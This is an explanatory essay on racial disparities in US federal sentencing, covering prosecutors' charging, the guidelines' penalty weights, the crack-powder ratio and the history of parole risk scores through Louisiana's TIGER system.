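Starr and Rehavi replied that the Commission had measured the gap from a baseline that was also changing. A hypothetical example shows how that can mislead. Before a reform, prosecutors' choices lead to guideline minimums of 50 months for white defendants and 60 for black defendants arrested for the same conduct, and judges impose those minimums. After the reform, the minimums are 50 and 54, and judges impose 50 and 57. A study that holds the guideline minimum constant finds that the racial gap rose from zero to 3 months. A study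 that starts from the arrest finds that it fell from 10 months to 7. Both findings are correct, and the second describes the difference in the time defendants serve.

Something like this happened between May 2003 and September 2009. Starr and Rehavi analyzed about 120,000 cases both ways. When they held the final offense level and mandatory minimum constant, the racial gap in sentences grew from about 3.2 months to 6.5. When they held the arrest offense constant instead, the gap fell from 12.7 months to 10.6, though that decrease could have been due to chance. Over the same years, the unexplained racial difference in offense levels shrank by almost one level, equivalent to about five months in the average case. The Commission had also held constant whether the judge departed from the guidelines, even though it was studying judges' freedom to depart.

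They then looked for a sudden change in the month of the decision, which gradual trends could not explain. They used five regional circuits where appeals courts had told judges to keep following the guidelines until the Supreme Court ruled. Departures from the guidelines jumped from about 30% of cases to 40%, so judges used their freedom at once. The racial gap in sentences did not jump. It may have fallen by 4 to 15 months, depending on the statistical model, but only two of the four estimates were statistically significant. The share of newly charged cases with mandatory minimums rose by 6 to 11 percentage points more for black defendants than for white defendants, but the spike faded within a few months.

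This is good evidence against the fear that judges would discriminate as soon as they were allowed to, but weaker evidence about the long run. New judges join the bench a few at a time, so if Yang is right that they were responsible for much of the increase, a test centred on one month would miss their effect. Starr and Rehavi have the better measure of whether sentences became more unequal between black and white men arrested for similar offences, and it shows no increase in inequality up to 2009.

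The Commission still compares people with similar guideline recommendations. Its *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) reported that black men's sentences were 13.4% longer than white men's in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Among those sent to prison, the difference was 4.7%, so much of the gap came from who got probation instead. Rehavi and Starr had found no unexplained racial difference in the chance of prison. The two studies cover different periods and mixes of crimes, but the contrast shows how much the choice of starting point can affect which official appears responsible.

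The Federal Public and Community Defenders, whose lawyers represent most poor defendants in 91 of the 94 federal districts, criticize mandatory minimums. In a letter supporting two Senate bills from 2017, they wrote that nearly 80% of people facing federal charges were black, Hispanic or Native American, and that their clients bore a disproportionate share of these sentences. The figures do not separate the effect of the mandatory minimum statutes from that of arrests or charging decisions.

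### When prosecutors held back

If prosecutors' charges control sentences, a change in charging should change sentences. Attorney General Eric Holder made such a change in August 2013, when he told federal prosecutors to stop charging mandatory minimums against low-level, nonviolent drug defendants with short records. Prosecutors could avoid the minimum by leaving the drug quantity out of the charge, because the Supreme Court had just ruled that a jury must find any fact that raises a minimum sentence.

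Many prosecutors complied. Reason's *Jeff Sessions Wants More Mandatory Minimums, Less Justice* cites an inspector general's survey in which 49% of respondents said they had changed their practice and another 20% said they had already avoided such charges. The Justice Department's *In Milestone for Sentencing Reform, Attorney General Holder Announces Record Reduction* reported the lowest rate on record of mandatory minimum charges in drug trafficking cases.

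Didwania (2026) found in *Charging Leniency and Federal Sentences* that sentences barely changed. An earlier draft of the study, *Mandatory Minimums and Federal Sentences*, covers about 55,000 drug defendants sentenced in the fourteen months before or after the memo and compares the roughly half who appeared to qualify for leniency with the rest. The average mandatory minimum that eligible defendants faced fell by about 24% relative to the others, but their sentences showed no detectable relative fall. A simpler before-and-after calculation put the drop in their sentences at 7%. Racial gaps in sentencing did not change measurably either.

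One possible reason is that most eligible defendants had little to gain from the policy. About 70% of them qualified for the safety valve, and Paul Hofer estimated early on that only 530 of the 6,780 defendants eligible in a single year would have received shorter sentences. Didwania tested this explanation on defendants whose records were slightly too long for the safety valve but short enough for Holder's policy. Their minimums fell by 22%, but their sentences did not change significantly.

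Didwania thinks it more likely that other rules reinforced the minimums. Holder had told prosecutors to keep reporting the full drug quantity to the judge. The Sentencing Commission had built its drug guidelines around the statutory minimums, so a quantity that would have triggered a ten-year minimum still produced a recommended range close to ten years. The guideline calculations did not change after the memo, and judges went below the recommended range about as often as before. The comparison may miss some of the memo's benefit, because ineligible defendants, who form the comparison group, received sentences about 11% shorter when they had an eligible co-defendant.

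The result counts against the simplest version of the hydraulic theory, in which whoever controls the charge controls the sentence. Prosecutors gave up a powerful charge, but a guideline that was no longer binding kept sentences roughly where they had been. The result also complicates Rehavi and Starr's estimate that eliminating the unexplained racial gap would eventually reduce the number of black men in federal custody by nearly 8,000, mostly through equal use of mandatory minimums. That estimate depends on the assumption that sentences would follow charges, which is probably safer for guns than for drugs, because a gun charge adds years to the sentence for another crime, while a drug minimum largely duplicates the guideline range.

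Power over charging also shifts to new people more often than power over sentencing, because federal judges serve for life while prosecutors answer to an attorney general whom the president appoints. Jeff Sessions withdrew Holder's policy in May 2017, and Lynch et al. (2021) found that charging practices shifted as individual Trump appointees took over the district offices. Merrick Garland restored many of Holder's limits in December 2022, according to the Brennan Center. In February 2025, Pam Bondi again told prosecutors to pursue the most serious charge they could readily prove.

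## Unequal rules applied equally: how the guidelines set their penalties

A sentencing table that everyone follows exactly can still entrench a racial gap by attaching many months to facts that turn up more often in one group's cases. If a fact adds *w* months, and it is present in a share *b* of one group's cases and a share *a* of the other's, its contribution to the gap between their averages is

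w × (b − a).

If a fact adds 60 months to a sentence and appears in 15% of one group's cases but 5% of the other's, it adds 6 months to the gap between the groups' average sentences. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the weights the Sentencing Commission chose.

### Averages of past practice

Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, was one of the Commission's first seven members. Breyer (1988) explains in *The Federal Sentencing Guidelines and the Key Compromises Upon Which They Rest* that some experts wanted the commissioners to rank crimes by seriousness and scale the punishments to match. The commissioners could not agree on a ranking. Breyer thought a committee in this position tends to trade, so that one member gets severe penalties for pollution, another gets them for whatever crime he finds repugnant, and punishments rise overall. Other experts wanted penalties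 that would deter crime, but they had no convincing data on how much crime a few extra months would prevent.

The commissioners based the penalties on what judges had typically done. *Fifteen Years of Guidelines Sentencing* (Hofer, Loeffler and colleagues, 2004), the Commission's review of its own system, describes how staff worked this out. They analysed 10,000 detailed case reports and less detailed records on more than 100,000 other sentences. From these they estimated the average prison term that offenders were likely to serve for each type of crime, which helped set the base offense level. They also estimated how much each aggravating or mitigating fact had changed sentences, and converted the results into added or subtracted levels.

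Commissioner Paul Robinson, who voted against the guidelines, described a less orderly process. In *Dissenting View of Commissioner Paul H. Robinson* (1987), he wrote that the commissioners had been "fiddling with the numbers" and adopted past averages as their main basis only in the last few weeks. His most serious objection was that an average of sensible sentences need not be sensible. One judge might give a young addict who sells drugs to acquaintances a long prison term to deter other sellers. Another might give him a very short term followed by treatment for his addiction. The average of the two is too short to deter anyone and provides no treatment.

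Robinson also complained that the averages covered only offenders who had gone to prison. About half of offenders had received something else, such as a fine or probation, so the "typical" sentence was too high. The research director told him that staff had sometimes adjusted for this. The penalties also weren't based on a systematic ranking of crimes, so a judge could give the same sentence for aggravated assault as for smuggling $11,000 worth of fish. Minnesota and Washington, which already had guidelines, had first chosen the purposes of sentencing and then set penalties to serve them.

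Congress overrode the averages for some of the most common serious cases. It ordered terms near the legal maximum for certain repeat offenders, and in 1986 it passed new mandatory minimums for drug crimes. The Commission forecast that its guidelines alone would add no more than 5,000 people to a federal prison population of 42,000. With the new laws included, it expected between 105,000 and 165,000 prisoners by 2002. The Commission probably underestimated the effect of its guidelines, since Hofer and colleagues later concluded that they had independently contributed to longer sentences, and substantially so.

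### What an average does with old bias

The Commission knew past sentencing was uneven. Breyer cites its finding that black bank robbers convicted in the South were likely to serve about 13 months longer than similar robbers convicted elsewhere. Averaging past sentences deals with this kind of bias fairly well. The table has one starting level for bank robbery, so the extra months raise that level a little for everybody and the racial difference within the crime disappears.

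Averaging past sentences doesn't remove a bias in how judges treated one crime compared with another. Before the guidelines, judges punished embezzlement, fraud and tax evasion more lightly than theft of a similar sum, often with simple probation. Embezzlers, unlike most thieves, usually hold a position of trust. A table that copied the averages would have made the judges' leniency toward respectable offenders a national rule. The commissioners noticed this pattern and set a short period of confinement for many white-collar crimes. They could easily have missed other patterns, because the statistics measured how much weight judges had given to a fact, not why.

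Inherited bias does not seem to explain most of the racial gap, however. Hofer and colleagues found that the gap between white and minority offenders' average sentences was relatively small before the guidelines. The gap between black offenders and others widened as the guidelines and new mandatory minimums took effect, and was largest in the mid-1990s. They concluded that the new policies, the most important of which was a rule written by Congress, weighed more heavily on black offenders than the factors judges had used when they were free to choose.

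### Five grams and five hundred

The basketball player Len Bias died in 1986 from an overdose of powder cocaine. The R Street Institute's *The EQUAL Act and the Federal Cocaine Sentencing Disparity* describes how his death set off a panic, though it centred on crack, the smokable form of the drug. Congress quickly passed a law under which 5 grams of crack brought the same five-year minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder. A letter from the Brennan Center, which supports equal penalties, quotes the criticism that Congress relied on assumptions from media accounts.

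| Weight that triggers the five-year minimum | Crack | Powder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 law | 5 g | 500 g | 100 to 1 |
| Commission's 2002 proposal | at least 25 g | 500 g | 20 to 1 |
| Law since 2010 | 28 g | 500 g | about 18 to 1 |
| EQUAL Act (not passed) | 500 g | 500 g | 1 to 1 |

The Commission copied the 100-to-1 ratio into its drug table. According to Hofer and colleagues, a heavy user might get through 5 grams of crack, worth under $1,000 on the street, in a weekend. Anyone with a stove and baking soda can make crack from powder, and dealers usually do so at the bottom of the supply chain. A street seller who bought a little powder and cooked it into 6 grams of crack therefore faced a five-year minimum, while the supplier who sold it to him from a stock of 400 grams did not.

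The Commission's research did not support such a large difference. Crack and powder are the same drug, but crack is more addictive than snorted powder because people smoke it. Injecting powder is even more harmful, though few people do it. Exposure before birth proved less harmful to babies than people had first feared, and no worse with crack than with powder.

In 2002, 81% of those sentenced for trafficking crack were black. The average prison term was 119 months for crack and 78 for powder. Hofer and colleagues projected that a 20-to-1 ratio would narrow the gap between black and white offenders' average prison terms by 9.2 months. Among drug traffickers, black offenders averaged 92.1 months and white offenders 57.9, a gap that the change would have cut by about half. Prosecutors might have responded to lower crack penalties by adding other charges, so the real benefit could have been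 smaller. The researchers judged that the crack-to-powder ratio accounted for more of the gap than any possible discrimination by judges.

### When a group gap is unjustified

A heavier burden on black defendants does not by itself make a sentencing rule unfair, because groups may commit a serious crime at different rates. Hofer and colleagues borrowed a test from employment law. If a rule has a significant adverse effect on one group, there should be sufficient evidence that it is needed for a purpose Congress set for sentencing: just punishment, deterrence, protecting the public from dangerous offenders, or rehabilitation. Without that evidence, they wrote, the rule might be considered unfair to the group.

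They thought the crack ratio failed, and they had similar doubts about the career offender rule. It applies to adults convicted of a violent or drug trafficking crime who have at least two earlier convictions of either kind. The guidelines put all of them in the highest criminal history category and tie their offense level to the statutory maximum sentence for their current crime. In 2000, black offenders made up 26% of everyone sentenced under the guidelines but 58% of the 1,279 people sentenced as career offenders, so a black offender was about four times as likely as any other to fall under the rule. Most qualified because the rule counts drug crimes. Police find it easier to make cases in open-air drug markets, which are mostly in poor minority neighbourhoods, so a black dealer may be more likely than a white one to have the convictions that trigger the rule.

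The usual defence of the rule is that long terms stop persistent criminals from committing more crimes. Hofer and colleagues doubted this for low-level drug sellers, because others quickly replace them. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that only 27% of career offenders who qualified through drug convictions alone reoffended within two years of leaving prison, compared with about 52% of those with violent convictions and 55% of everyone in the highest criminal history category. Long sentences could have lowered the 27% figure, because older people commit fewer crimes, but career offenders with violent convictions also served long sentences and reoffended almost twice as often.

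They also criticized the mandatory extra years for carrying a gun, which fell disproportionately on black offenders, and the rule that counted some minor traffic violations toward a defendant's criminal history.

Hardly any penalty could pass a strict version of the test. The commissioners had resorted to averages because nobody could link small differences in punishment to the prevention of crime. No one can show, for example, that a robber needs 46 months rather than 40. Just punishment is even harder to test, because a defender of the crack ratio can insist that selling crack is a worse crime. Almost every rule therefore survives if its critics have to produce the evidence, but almost none would if its defenders had to.

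This objection is weaker when lawmakers have given factual reasons for a penalty. Congress believed that crack was especially harmful and meant the five- and ten-year minimums for serious or high-level traffickers. Researchers could check both points. They found that the harms did not justify the ratio and that most people serving more than five years for crack were low-level street dealers. Researchers can count reoffending by career offenders just as easily. Where a penalty rests only on a moral judgement about which crimes are worse, researchers can measure the gap between groups, but people will still disagree about whether the judgement justifies it.

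The same review attributed most of the racial gap to legitimate differences in offenders' crimes and records, but some of those differences may result from the unequal charging that Rehavi and Starr later found.

### How long repeal takes

Even if rules can be unfair in this way, there is still an argument for writing them down. Before the guidelines, researchers could not explain most of the variation in federal sentences. By 2004 the rules explained about 80% of it, according to Hofer and colleagues. Critics can look up a written penalty, calculate its effect on each group and ask Congress to change it for every courtroom at once. The extra 13 months that black bank robbers served in the South came from no written rule that Congress could repeal.

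The crack ratio is a hard test of this argument, because Congress took 24 years to reduce it even though the evidence against it was official and public within a decade. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Fair Sentencing Act Fact Sheet* (2023) lists Commission reports in 1995, 1997 and 2002 that recommended changing the crack thresholds. It also quotes a 1997 letter from 27 federal judges telling Congress that the disparity "cannot be justified". Bills to lower the ratio failed repeatedly between 1993 and 2009. According to an opinion column, Townhall's *Congress Misses Another Chance to Correct Blatantly Unjust Crack Penalties* (2022), black legislators who had supported the law turned against it, and Joe Biden, who helped to establish the ratio as a senator, took 16 years to concede that "we may not have gotten it right".

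The Commission could change its own table but not the statute. In 2007 it lowered the crack guideline by two levels, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report to the Congress* (2015) calls an interim measure. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 then cut the ratio to about 18 to 1 and ended the five-year minimum for simple possession of crack. The Act did not help people already sentenced, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) explains. The First Step Act of 2018 applied the 2010 changes retroactively and benefited about 4,000 prisoners. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that some low-level offenders did not qualify, as Townhall's *Biden Backs Bill Aimed at Ending Crack, Powder Cocaine Sentencing Disparity* (2021) reported.

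In September 2021 the House of Representatives voted 361 to 66 for the EQUAL Act, which would have ended the difference between crack and powder penalties. The bill stalled in the Senate, according to Princeton University (2024), and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2023. Meanwhile, Attorney General Merrick Garland had advised prosecutors to handle crack cases under the powder guidelines. That advice is hard to reconcile with Pam Bondi's later charging order. The 18-to-1 ratio remains in place forty years after the original law.

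It now affects far fewer people. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Crack Cocaine Trafficking* counts 472 cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 1,088 in 2021, and 73% of the defendants were black. The median case involved between 112 and 196 grams. The Commission's *Powder Cocaine Trafficking* puts the median powder case in fiscal year 2024 between 5 and 15 kilograms. That is at least 25 times as much, yet the base offense level for the median powder case was only four levels higher. Of the powder defendants, 21% were black and 72% Hispanic.

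Much of the relief for crack defendants now comes from judges. In *Kimbrough*, a crack case, the Supreme Court allowed judges to reject a guideline on policy grounds. In fiscal 2025 the average guideline minimum for crack was 111 months, and the average sentence was 70 months. Only a quarter of sentences fell within the recommended range. Judges have softened a rule that Congress would not fully repeal, but their discretion has also made sentences less consistent since *Booker*.

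The career offender rule has attracted less attention and changed less. It covered 13% of crack defendants in fiscal 2025, compared with 2.8% of powder defendants in fiscal 2024. The Commission proposed several changes to the rule's definitions in early 2026 (PolicyRisk, *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts*). The seven amendments it adopted that April did not include an overhaul of those definitions (Resch, *U.S. Sentencing Commission*). In August the Commission made it a priority to evaluate the guidelines against the mission Congress gave it in 1984 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026).

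The argument that written rules make harm easier to measure therefore holds up well, but the argument that they make it easier to remove is much weaker. Researchers could identify the harm because the ratio was published, but removing the ratio took a majority in Congress, and until then even judges who thought the rule unjust had to apply it. Hidden prejudice might well have lasted longer, though it would not have bound every judge.

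Repeal also tends not to help people already in prison. The First Step Act reduced other penalties, including those for repeat drug offenders, but only for future sentences. Weiss argues in *Second Looks for Sentencing Equality* (2026) that letting judges reconsider individual sentences can reduce disparities that legislatures and prosecutors created, even though judges differ. Some federal judges had been doing this by treating a later change in the law as an "extraordinary and compelling" reason for release. The Supreme Court ended the practice in May 2026 in *Rutherford v. United States* (Reason, *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust*, 2026).

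## Parole by table, from Illinois to the federal parole guidelines

For much of the twentieth century, parole boards decided when American prisoners were released. In the typical system, as Harcourt describes it, a prisoner became eligible for release after about a third of the maximum term. Every state had adopted some version of this system by 1970. Its supporters wanted punishment to fit the offender and the causes of his crime, as treatment fits a patient, and a judge could not know at sentencing how long the treatment would take.

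In Illinois in the mid-1920s, a supervisor and three assistants were responsible for more than 7,000 prisoners. They spent two or three minutes with each man they saw, and their papers were so disordered that researchers later needed a day or more to sort out and read a single file. The researchers concluded that the officials had "guessed" men out of prison.

During an escape in 1926, prisoners armed with scissors killed a deputy warden. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, recount that police searched his office and found letters showing that he and other prominent officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. To contain the scandal, the governor appointed a commission of outside experts, two law professors and a sociologist.

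Meanwhile, in 1927, the legislature expanded the parole board to ten members and paid for investigators. The chairman said that members now usually talked to a prisoner three or four times before releasing him, and he called the decision their "net collected judgment". The commission still had doubts. Statements from trial judges and prosecutors influenced the board most, and the commission found that these often got the facts wrong. Its sociologist, Ernest Burgess of the University of Chicago, proposed using arithmetic in parole decisions.

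### One point for each good sign

In 1923 Hornell Hart, a child-welfare researcher in Iowa, had already suggested giving each prisoner a "prognostic score". If a man scored 21 points, the parole board could look up earlier prisoners with about the same score and might find that 80% of them had violated parole. Hart never built such a score, but Burgess published one in 1928.

Burgess took 1,000 consecutive cases from each of the state's three main prisons for men, Pontiac, Menard and Joliet. All the men had left prison at least two and a half years earlier. He grouped them by facts such as their offence, age, marriage, work record and past convictions, and compared how often each group had violated parole. The score had 21 factors, each worth one point, and a man earned the point if his group had violated less often than average. At Joliet, for example, 28.4% of all parolees had violated.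 The rate for men classed as farm boys was 16.7%, so by Joliet's figures a farm boy would earn a point for his "social type". The rate for men whom psychiatrists called "egocentric" was 38.0%, so a man with that label would earn no point for personality.

About 26% of the 3,000 men had violated parole. The rate was 1.5% among those with 16 to 21 points and 76% among those with 2 to 4. But Burgess calculated these rates on the same men whose outcomes he had used to decide what earned a point. A score usually looks better on the cases used to create it than on new ones, because it reflects chance features of those cases as well as any lasting pattern.

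Some of his categories were also weak. The table gives the percentage of men of several social types who violated parole.

| Social type | Pontiac | Menard | Joliet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parolees | 22.1 | 26.5 | 28.4 |
| Farm boy | 11.0 | 10.2 | 16.7 |
| Hobo | 14.3 | 46.8 | 70.5 |
| Recent immigrant | 36.8 | 16.7 | 4.0 |
| Ne'er-do-well | 32.8 | 25.6 | 63.0 |
| Drug addict | 4.3 | 66.7 | 83.3 |

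In the parole figures, being a hobo was a good sign at Pontiac but close to the worst sign at Joliet. Only the farm boys did better than average at all three prisons. Some of the groups were probably tiny. A rate of 83.3%, for instance, could come from five violators among six men. The prisons also held different kinds of men, and whoever read the files had to decide who was a hobo and who was a ne'er-do-well, a man who did not live entirely by crime but never stayed out of trouble for long.

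Other factors brought officials' opinions back in. Burgess counted whether the judge and prosecutor had recommended leniency, whether the prisoner had pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and what the prison psychiatrist predicted. If men with a recommendation for leniency violated parole less often than average, a prisoner with one gained a point. The commission had complained about the board's reliance on these statements.

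Burgess did not want the score to settle every case. If a man's chances were about even, he wrote, the board could release him before his maximum term ended and supervise him more closely, while parole officers could spend less time on men who would probably succeed without their attention.

### Race as a black mark

One of Burgess's factors was the nationality or race of the prisoner's father. He found the fewest violations among recent immigrant groups such as Italians, Poles and Lithuanians, and the most among older ones such as the Irish, British and Germans. This contradicted the prejudice of many Americans, who blamed crime on immigrants from southern and eastern Europe. He noted that 569 of the 3,000 men were black but did not report how often they violated parole.

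Race also entered through the type of neighbourhood. According to Stevenson and Cox, the historian Benjamin Wiggins found in Burgess's notes that two of the nine neighbourhood categories were "negro neighborhoods" and "negro rooming house neighborhoods".

Clark Tibbitts, who had been a research assistant on the Illinois study, was more open about using race. In 1931 he published his own score, based on 3,000 young men paroled from Pontiac, which gave white marks for favourable facts and black marks for unfavourable ones. Stevenson and Cox report that prisoners got black marks for being black and for coming from a black neighbourhood or returning to one. In a segregated city these facts largely overlapped, so the score could penalise a prisoner more than once for his race.

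This is the simplest kind of entrenchment, because a clerk with no prejudice who filled in Tibbitts's form correctly would still rate a black prisoner as a worse risk than a white prisoner with the same record. Even if the mark accurately reflected how black parolees had done, the score treated two otherwise identical men differently because of their race. The count may also have been biased, since a violation went into the records only if an officer noticed and reported it.

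Parole scores did not have to include race. In 1930 Eleanor and Sheldon Glueck, a married research team at Harvard, published one that used six facts about a man's offence, record, work and mental health, and left out race and ethnicity.

### The dispute over where the tables came from

Stevenson and Cox argue that the early scores grew out of eugenic criminology, the belief that crime is committed mostly by people who are defective from birth. Its supporters liked sentences without a fixed end because officials could soon release "normal" offenders who had slipped in a moment of weakness and hold the others for as long as the law allowed. Holding them also kept them from having children. Officials needed a way to tell the two kinds apart, and mathematical statistics, which researchers had developed largely in pursuit of eugenic goals, offered one.

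The connection is plain for some of the pioneers. Hart's father was a reformer who wanted to confine "defective delinquents" in colonies, and Hart wrote that the children of the weak-minded and the criminal "dilute and poison the race". The Gluecks, whose score ignored race, wanted panels of psychiatrists and other medical experts to set sentences and to keep dangerous people locked up for life if necessary.

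The evidence on Burgess is mixed. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society and co-wrote a textbook that praised the eugenicist Charles Davenport. But he was best known for explaining crime by poverty, ethnic friction and constant turnover of residents in city neighbourhoods, and the historian Morgan Shahan writes that he did not believe in the "born criminal". Stevenson and Cox concede that his membership was typical of his time and that he wrote little about biological causes. Their better evidence is the score itself. Only one of its 21 factors, the prisoner's punishment record, could have measured whether he had reformed. Almost all the others were fixed by the day he was sentenced, so the board could learn from the score what type of man had entered prison, but very little about whether he had changed there.

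Harcourt argues instead that individualised punishment was a statistical project from the start, delayed only by a lack of money and staff. The law professors who called for it in 1909 wanted to study each offender's heredity, temperament, youth and home, and to compare how different treatments worked on different kinds of men. In Harcourt's account, the desire to predict outlasted the theories of the 1920s. Later scores dropped the social types and psychiatric labels and relied increasingly on the criminal record.

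The two accounts overlap, since heredity was the first item on the law professors' list. The figures on immigrants slightly support Harcourt, because a table designed to confirm eugenic beliefs would be unlikely to give Italians and Poles credit. The lack of any real measure of reform supports Stevenson and Cox, although Burgess could use only what the files contained.

Stevenson and Cox do not think these origins discredit the risk scores that courts and parole boards use today. They accept that a score may be no worse than a judge's intuition, and that officials could use one to decide who gets help. But they object that officials mostly use scores to confine people for crimes they have not yet committed, and they ask whether "high risk" has become a polite term for the born criminal.

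### What boards did with the forecasts

Illinois began to use Burgess's method in 1932–33, and a 1933 law provided for "sociologists and actuarians" to make a prediction for every man who came up for parole. The forecast was an aid to the board, which still made the decision. The presence of a forecast in every file does not show how much weight the members gave it.

The state's first prison actuary, Ferris Laune, argued that fixed facts about a man's past were not enough to determine the best time to release him, and that the board should try to measure his attitudes, which change. In his own unsuccessful attempt to improve the tables, he and Nathan Leopold, who was serving a life sentence for the murder of a teenage boy, collected prisoners' "hunches" about which fellow inmates would succeed. Their list of warning signs included stupidity and an excessive interest in clothes, and they proposed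 judging intelligence by a different standard for each race. Shahan found that the official method remained the same at Joliet and Menard from 1934 until at least 1940, and at Pontiac into the 1950s. By 1961 only one other state was using statistical prediction in parole decisions.

Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues worked with the U.S. Board of Parole in the early 1970s. In *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making*, they reported that the decision-makers considered even reliable prediction tables to be of marginal use. Yet the tables influenced their own estimates of a prisoner's risk, and there was some evidence that seeing a table changed the average time prisoners served. The researchers also found that board members looked for different facts, and sometimes relied on different facts to reach the same conclusion.

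### The federal grid

The federal board then adopted written guidelines for the whole decision. Its members already rated cases on the severity of the offence, the risk of failure, behaviour in prison and participation in prison programmes. Gottfredson and colleagues showed that these ratings could predict what the board would normally decide, which turned an unwritten policy into one that people could read and criticise. The board introduced the guidelines in 1972–73 as a grid, with six rows for offence severity and four columns for risk. Each box gave the range of time that such prisoners customarily served before release.

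The column came from the Salient Factor Score, which the board's researchers built from the records of 902 people who left federal prisons in early 1970. In *Parole Decision-Making*, Hoffman and Beck (1974) describe testing 66 pieces of information and keeping nine. They counted a release as a success if, within two years, the person had received no new sentence of 60 days or more, had not returned to prison for breaking the rules of release, and was not wanted for absconding.

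The researchers dropped some facts that predicted well. For example, they left out arrests that had not led to a conviction because they thought it unethical to hold these against a prisoner. They also dropped facts that largely repeated others, which avoided the kind of double counting that Tibbitts's score allowed. Race was not among the nine items, although it was one of only four factors in California's first parole score.

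Like Burgess, Hoffman and Beck simply added up points. More elaborate formulas fitted the original cases better but lost their advantage on new ones, and examiners made fewer mistakes with simple addition. The score works like this for an invented prisoner serving time for driving a stolen car across a state line:

| Item | This prisoner | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier convictions (none = 2, one or two = 1) | Two | 1 |
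| Earlier terms in custody (none = 2, one or two = 1) | One | 1 |
| First locked up at 18 or older | No, at 17 | 0 |
| Present offence did not involve car theft | It did | 0 |
| No earlier failure on parole | True | 1 |
| No dependence on heroin, cocaine or barbiturates | True | 1 |
| Finished high school or an equivalent | No | 0 |
| At least six months of work or full-time school in the last two years of freedom | Yes | 1 |
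| Plans to live with spouse or children | Yes, his wife | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6 of 11** |

Six points put him in the "good" column, which ran from 6 to 8. Suppose, using invented figures, that the grid gave 18 to 22 months for an offence like his in that column and 22 to 27 months in the "fair" column next to it. If his wife left him before the hearing, he would drop to 5 points and might serve several months longer. In Hoffman and Beck's test cases, 76% of people with 6 points succeeded and 71% of people with 5, so a difference of only 5 percentage points in the success rate separated people whom the grid assigned different ranges of months.

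Examiners could make a decision outside the range if they explained why in writing and another examiner approved. They could also replace a score they thought substantially wrong with their own written judgement.

The score sorted risks only roughly when tested on 1,581 people whose records the researchers had not used to build it. The success rate was 55% in the "poor" column, 68% in "fair", 79% in "good" and 91% in "very good". That spread is much narrower than the one Burgess reported, though he defined failure differently. The correlation between score and outcome was 0.28, down from 0.32 in the original sample. A perfect score would have reached about 0.75. Hoffman and Beck compared the score to a weather report. A 60% chance of rain helps you decide whether to take an umbrella, but it does not tell you whether it will rain today.

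Officials also took the facts from prison files, which often contained errors and contradictions. Gottfredson and colleagues considered this a fundamental obstacle to better decisions. The problem also affected examiners who ignored the score, because they read the same files.

### Whether time served became more equal

The grid was supposed to make release fairer by treating similar prisoners alike. The evidence from its designers is indirect. Board members and hearing examiners agreed closely about which offences were more serious, so two of them would usually choose the same row, and most of the score came from facts they could look up. Both are good reasons to expect consistency, but neither shows whether similar prisoners served more similar time after the guidelines than before.

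The grid could also only partly correct for differences between judges, because prisoners could not be paroled before they were eligible. Suppose two men committed the same crime and had the same grid range of 18 to 22 months, but one judge imposed three years and the other nine. If each man becomes eligible after a third of his sentence, the first can leave within the range, at about 20 months, but the second cannot leave before 36. The six-year difference between their sentences has shrunk to 16 months, a large improvement, but the man with the harsher judge still serves almost twice as long.

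Hofer and colleagues calculated, in unpublished work, that federal judges had less influence over time served than over the sentences they announced, which is consistent with this. The calculation doesn't show how much parole examiners differed from one another in scoring a prisoner, choosing a point in the range or deciding to go outside it.

### Why parole release disappeared

Within a few years of the federal grid, states began to abolish parole boards' power to release prisoners. Maine was the first, in 1975. Illinois, where parole prediction began, followed in the late 1970s, and in 1984 Congress abolished parole for future federal prisoners in the law that created the federal sentencing guidelines. By 1996 more than ten jurisdictions had ended parole release and another twenty-five had guidelines for it. A 1994 federal law encouraged the change by offering states billions of dollars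 in grants on condition that they adopt sentencing guidelines, eliminate parole and make prisoners serve at least 85% of their terms.

Parole depended on the belief that prisons reformed people and that experts could tell when they had. The Gluecks had challenged the claim that prisons reformed people in 1930, when they reported that about 80% of 500 men released from a Massachusetts reformatory had failed, although they counted some misconduct that was not criminal. The belief faded in the last third of the twentieth century, while complaints about leniency and racial discrimination strengthened the case for fixed sentences.

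The scores probably weakened the case for parole too. The severity of a prisoner's offence and seven of the nine items in the Salient Factor Score were already settled when he arrived. Only his schooling and his plans for living with his family could still change. If the settled facts determined the release date, a judge could announce it at sentencing, and no parole board was needed to decide it. Harcourt notes that the sentencing guidelines in states such as Minnesota, Oregon and Washington grew partly out of their parole guidelines.

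### Louisiana's cut-off

In 2024 Louisiana passed a law ending parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August of that year. Under another law, most people already in prison can ask for parole only if a computerised score called TIGER rates them a low risk. ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News found in a 2025 investigation that no other state uses a score to exclude prisoners from parole automatically. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high risk rating, though some of them were ineligible for parole anyway.

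The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed TIGER with a $1.75 million federal grant that grew out of a programme to reduce prison populations. They intended it to identify the prisoners who most needed counselling, drug treatment or job training. The parole board began to consider the scores, along with other evidence, in 2018. LSU reported in 2021 that a low-risk rating had helped to free Theortric Givens, who had spent 44 years in Angola prison and later opened a furniture business.

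Under the new law, the same number can make a prisoner ineligible for parole before a hearing. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug crimes. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, officials wrote that his moderate rating made him ineligible. One reason for the rating was that he had once violated his parole from a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

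Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record when he went before the board in 2021. His warden praised his work in prison, one member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober and working as a truck driver. Many people in a moderate-risk group will succeed, so his success does not prove the score was wrong, but it shows what a hearing could add. If 40 of every 100 prisoners in a group will reoffend, a board can try to find the other 60, while an automatic cut-off keeps all 100 in prison.

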